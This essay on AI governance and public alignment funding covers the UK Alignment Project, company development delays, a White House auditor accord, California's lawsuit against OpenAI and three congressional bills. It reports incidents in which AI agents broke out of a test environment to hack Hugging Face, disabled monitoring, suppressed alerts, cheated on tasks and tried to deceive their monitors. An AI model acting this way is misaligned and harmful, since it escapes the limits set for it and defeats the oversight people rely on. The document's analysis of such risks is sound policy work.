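Governments can officially list loss of control as a risk without funding work to prevent it. Britain and several partners have funded alignment research directly since 2025. American officials mostly turned to checking and enforcement, especially after July 2026, when an OpenAI system under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By December the White House had agreed on audits with six companies, California had sued OpenAI, and members of Congress had drafted three substantial bills.

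### Why the public should pay

Companies profit from some alignment work, so the case for spending public money on it isn't obvious. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, define alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. A government that pays to make chatbots more useful in this way may only replace money the developer would have spent anyway. They conclude that governments, international organisations and foundations should look for work that reduces large-scale risks a lot compared with how much it adds to usefulness.

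They give an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of how much the two can differ. OpenAI first trained it only to be as helpful as possible to its users. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI trained it further to refuse such requests, and nobody claims that the company meant to release the early version. But a grant for "alignment" that paid only for the first stage would have made the system more dangerous.

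Guest and colleagues describe four ways support for alignment could backfire. It may advance capabilities more than safeguards, or make people falsely confident that a system is safe. It may help an owner with bad intentions by making the system obey them better. It may also push a system into a "dangerous valley", much like Krueger's "ditch of danger", where deployment benefits the developer but not society.

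Some invented figures show how the valley arises. Suppose deploying a system earns its developer $2.5 billion and brings everyone else benefits worth another $2.5 billion. A disaster would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. The developer gains on average if the chance of disaster is below 25 per cent, but society as a whole gains only if it is below 5 per cent. If alignment research cuts the risk from 40 per cent to 20 per cent, the developer deploys a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, and society loses $15 billion on average. If the research cuts the risk to 2 per cent, society gains $3 billion on average.

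Guest and colleagues propose institutional remedies for the valley, including a licensing regime in which a regulator could block deployments that carry more risk than society accepts, and security strong enough to stop reckless groups from stealing a model. They are confident that such measures can make public support for alignment very beneficial overall, and they treat alignment and governance as complementary.

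### The Alignment Project

The British institute launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. The UK government's official call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, offered grants typically of £50,000 to £1 million. The backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, British research agencies and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Some of the money also comes from Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which would use the results.

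The project awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute, or roughly £450,000 each. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). About one in thirteen succeeded, and the winners work in eight countries. They include LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, and four Canadian researchers, two of them fellows of the Alberta institute Amii (2026). Griffin expected a second round to open in the summer of 2026.

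The projects do fairly well on the test Guest and colleagues proposed. They cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, fields a company would be unlikely to turn to first to improve a chatbot. The number of rejected applications also suggests that money was scarce, though it doesn't show how many of them were good.

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, made the case for the fund at its launch by calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". UK ministers also argued that solving it would help the economy, because a lack of trust is holding back the adoption of AI. This economic argument is a weaker case for public spending, since firms that want customers to trust their products already have reason to earn that trust.

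The project's first round comes to around $36 million, less than a quarter of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution. The project is a clear case of governance supporting alignment, because a public body raises the money and researchers propose how to use it.

The United States made a smaller commitment. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also of July 2025, recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, but didn't say how much to spend on it. Alignment researchers work on all three subjects. But the plan's rationale was that engineers often can't explain why a model produced an output, which makes advanced AI hard to rely on in defence and wherever lives are at stake. This concern for predictable tools is closer to the British argument about adoption than to Irving's.

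### New names for the institutes

Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* mentioned the American change in its subtitle.

Alignment work in Britain continued after the institute's name changed. The Alignment Project started five months later, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page still describes its purpose as solving problems in both security and safety. In the United States, the Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A misaligned model might contribute to any of these, but testers can look for dangerous capabilities without asking what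 a model is trying to do. However, CAISI kept a role in the research programme that the Action Plan recommended.

Alignment research inside these institutes is part of governance in an administrative sense, because a minister can expand, rename or drop it without the researchers' agreement. The nesting claim is true in this sense, but only for the small part of the field that works for governments.

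### Decisions inside the companies

The companies made the decisions with the most immediate effect. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI had not noticed its agent's hacking, which went on for days, until well after others had contained it.

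In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed the company by only weeks.

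The decision not to sell depended on both alignment and governance. Researchers designed the tests and found the fault, and managers had a standard that made the fault a reason not to sell. This was governance in Dafoe's sense, although no law was involved and the company could have changed its standard.

Anthropic delayed its next model for a different reason, to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities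 research.

This is a clear case of governance supporting alignment, since the company delayed training to give its researchers more time. The delay may not have helped much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. That gap is plausible when one company delays one stage of its work, because its other research continues and so does everyone else's.

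The delay could still help more than the forecast implies. If Anthropic moves staff and computing power to security and alignment during the six weeks, that work benefits even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But the estimate is in days, which should discourage anyone who hopes that voluntary pauses will give alignment research months or years.

### Auditors by the end of the year

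Outsiders could verify little of this. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord meant to change that. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

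The companies agreed dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

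The auditors should therefore arrive about a month before the standards they will audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The accord's controls are supposed to monitor certain critical areas that nobody has fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American news site Semafor. If a company's own definition left out deception by its models, its auditor might never look for it.

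The companies will also choose the auditors, and presumably pay them. One of the world's largest accounting firms audited Enron, one of the failures of control that Dafoe cited in 2018. Financial auditors at least work to public accounting rules. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August the White House had declined to publish the framework it would use to vet frontier models before release. Only a select group of companies would know the details, so other researchers could not tell whether it tested for misalignment.

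The accord sets out a partnership in which engineers build the controls while auditors and directors check them. How far this happens in practice depends on the standards due in January.

### California's lawsuit

State officials moved faster. Fifteen states, led by Iowa, demanded an explanation from OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

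On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes Bonta's two main claims. The first is that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which makes it a "public nuisance" under state law. Officials have long used this idea against polluters, and it suits cases of harm to outsiders. The second is that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

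Many of his allegations concern misalignment. He accuses OpenAI of building models that fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks, try to deceive the systems that monitor them, and attack third parties. He called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It said it takes misalignment seriously and has published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions.

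The reply describes misalignment as an unsolved scientific problem, while the suit describes it as the result of a company's choices. Both can be accurate. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a highly capable agent will never try to escape a test, but OpenAI chose to run this one in an environment it could escape from. Of all these cases, the suit comes closest to the nesting claim, because it treats the alignment failure as one kind of corporate misconduct. California does not need a theory of alignment to argue that a firm should not expose others to a system it can't control.

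The orders a court can usefully make depend on what engineers know how to do. A court can tell a company to isolate its test systems better, keep records and report breaches, but it can't usefully order the company to make its models aligned.

The suit may also discourage companies from reporting safety problems. Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later paper which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. If such reports become evidence for the prosecution, companies have a reason to publish fewer of them, or to look less hard for problems. Bonta's complaint that OpenAI is not transparent enough also gives companies a reason to disclose, since silence can count against them too. A duty to report would work better than either incentive,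 because a company that had to disclose would gain nothing by keeping quiet.

California's frontier AI law already includes such a duty, which covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the laws of California and New York with an early federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft would have counted some incidents that caused no actual harm, which the state laws mostly don't. But it left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, the kind of incident that is most informative about alignment.

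### Three bills

The original FRONTIER Act grew out of the same framework. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. By early December there were also two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, none of which is law.

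| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules before release | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval | Models must meet government standards |
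| Limits on the pace of development | None directly | None directly | CAISI could set them |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a considerable change from June 2025, when a Senate committee was trying to save a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation by tying it to broadband subsidies.

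The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description closely, so a court might not have to decide whether an AI company can be a public nuisance. The rule would also make developers pay for misalignment itself. In the valley example, the developer deploys because $90 billion of the damage falls on other people. If it had to pay the full $100 billion, it would deploy only when the chance of disaster was below 2.5 per cent. That is stricter than society's break-even point of 5 per cent, because the developer would bear the whole loss but receive only half of the benefit. No company could pay $100 billion for every disaster, however, so liability works best for harms of moderate size.

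CAISI could also require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities, or the inputs to their development, within set limits, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. With these powers, the state would hold back the technology so that safety work can keep up, which is governance supporting alignment. The licensing and testing rules in the bills fit the nesting claim better, because a regulator could consider a model's alignment before allowing its release, along with whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

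The SAFE AI draft's biggest weakness, in their view, is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months. Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027 and the president signed it the same day, those measures would begin in July 2028. Christiano warned of a high risk of takeover within three years, a period that ends in November 2029, so more than half of it would pass before the main provisions took effect.

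### What a regulator can measure

Staff and tools are constraints as well as time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for regulation, observes that a rule requiring tests before release "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". The agency would need enough of both to keep up with every frontier release. The commentary adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could perhaps run the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The SAFE AI draft relies on the government for assessments, while the other two bills rely on private assessors.

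More staff would not help if the tests were poor. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerously misaligned, and that the regulator's test catches 60 per cent of those but wrongly fails 10 per cent of the sound ones. The test stops 12 dangerous models and 8 sound ones. Of the 80 that pass, 8 are dangerous, so the share of dangerous models on the market falls from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. If each of those 8 caused a disaster of the size in the valley example, society would still lose from the average release, because it breaks even when 5 per cent of released models are dangerous. To reach that figure, the test would have to catch more than four-fifths of the dangerous models, and keep doing so as models got better at deceiving their testers, which Bonta says OpenAI's models already try to do.

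Governance therefore depends on technical work as much as technical work depends on governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a research agenda for technical AI governance, which it defines as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. According to the paper, this work can identify where intervention is needed, help people judge whether a proposed measure would be effective, and provide mechanisms for enforcement, incentives or compliance.

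Each use has an example from 2026. OpenAI's finding that its agents could disable monitoring showed where to intervene. The forecast that a six-week delay would gain 2 or 3 days was an assessment of a measure's effectiveness. The tests that led OpenAI to shelve a model are a compliance mechanism, though for a private standard rather than a public one.

Technical AI governance falls on both sides of the line that Dafoe drew in 2018 between safety and governance. It is the best case for the nesting claim, because its engineers work specifically to make rules enforceable. But it differs from alignment research. For example, software that lets a company prove to an inspector how much computing power it used does not change what the resulting model will try to do.

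The difference affects which laws are practical first. CAISI could probably enforce a limit on inputs, such as computing power, well before it could enforce a limit on capabilities, since counting chips is easier than measuring what a model can do. But a limit on inputs becomes looser as methods improve. If training became three times as efficient in a year, a company could do the equivalent of three times as much training within the same limit on computing power. The regulator would then have to measure capabilities or keep tightening the limit based on an estimate of how fast methods were improving. To license models according to whether they were trying to do what their operators wanted, the regulator would need a reliable test of motives, and the people trying to build one are mostly alignment researchers.
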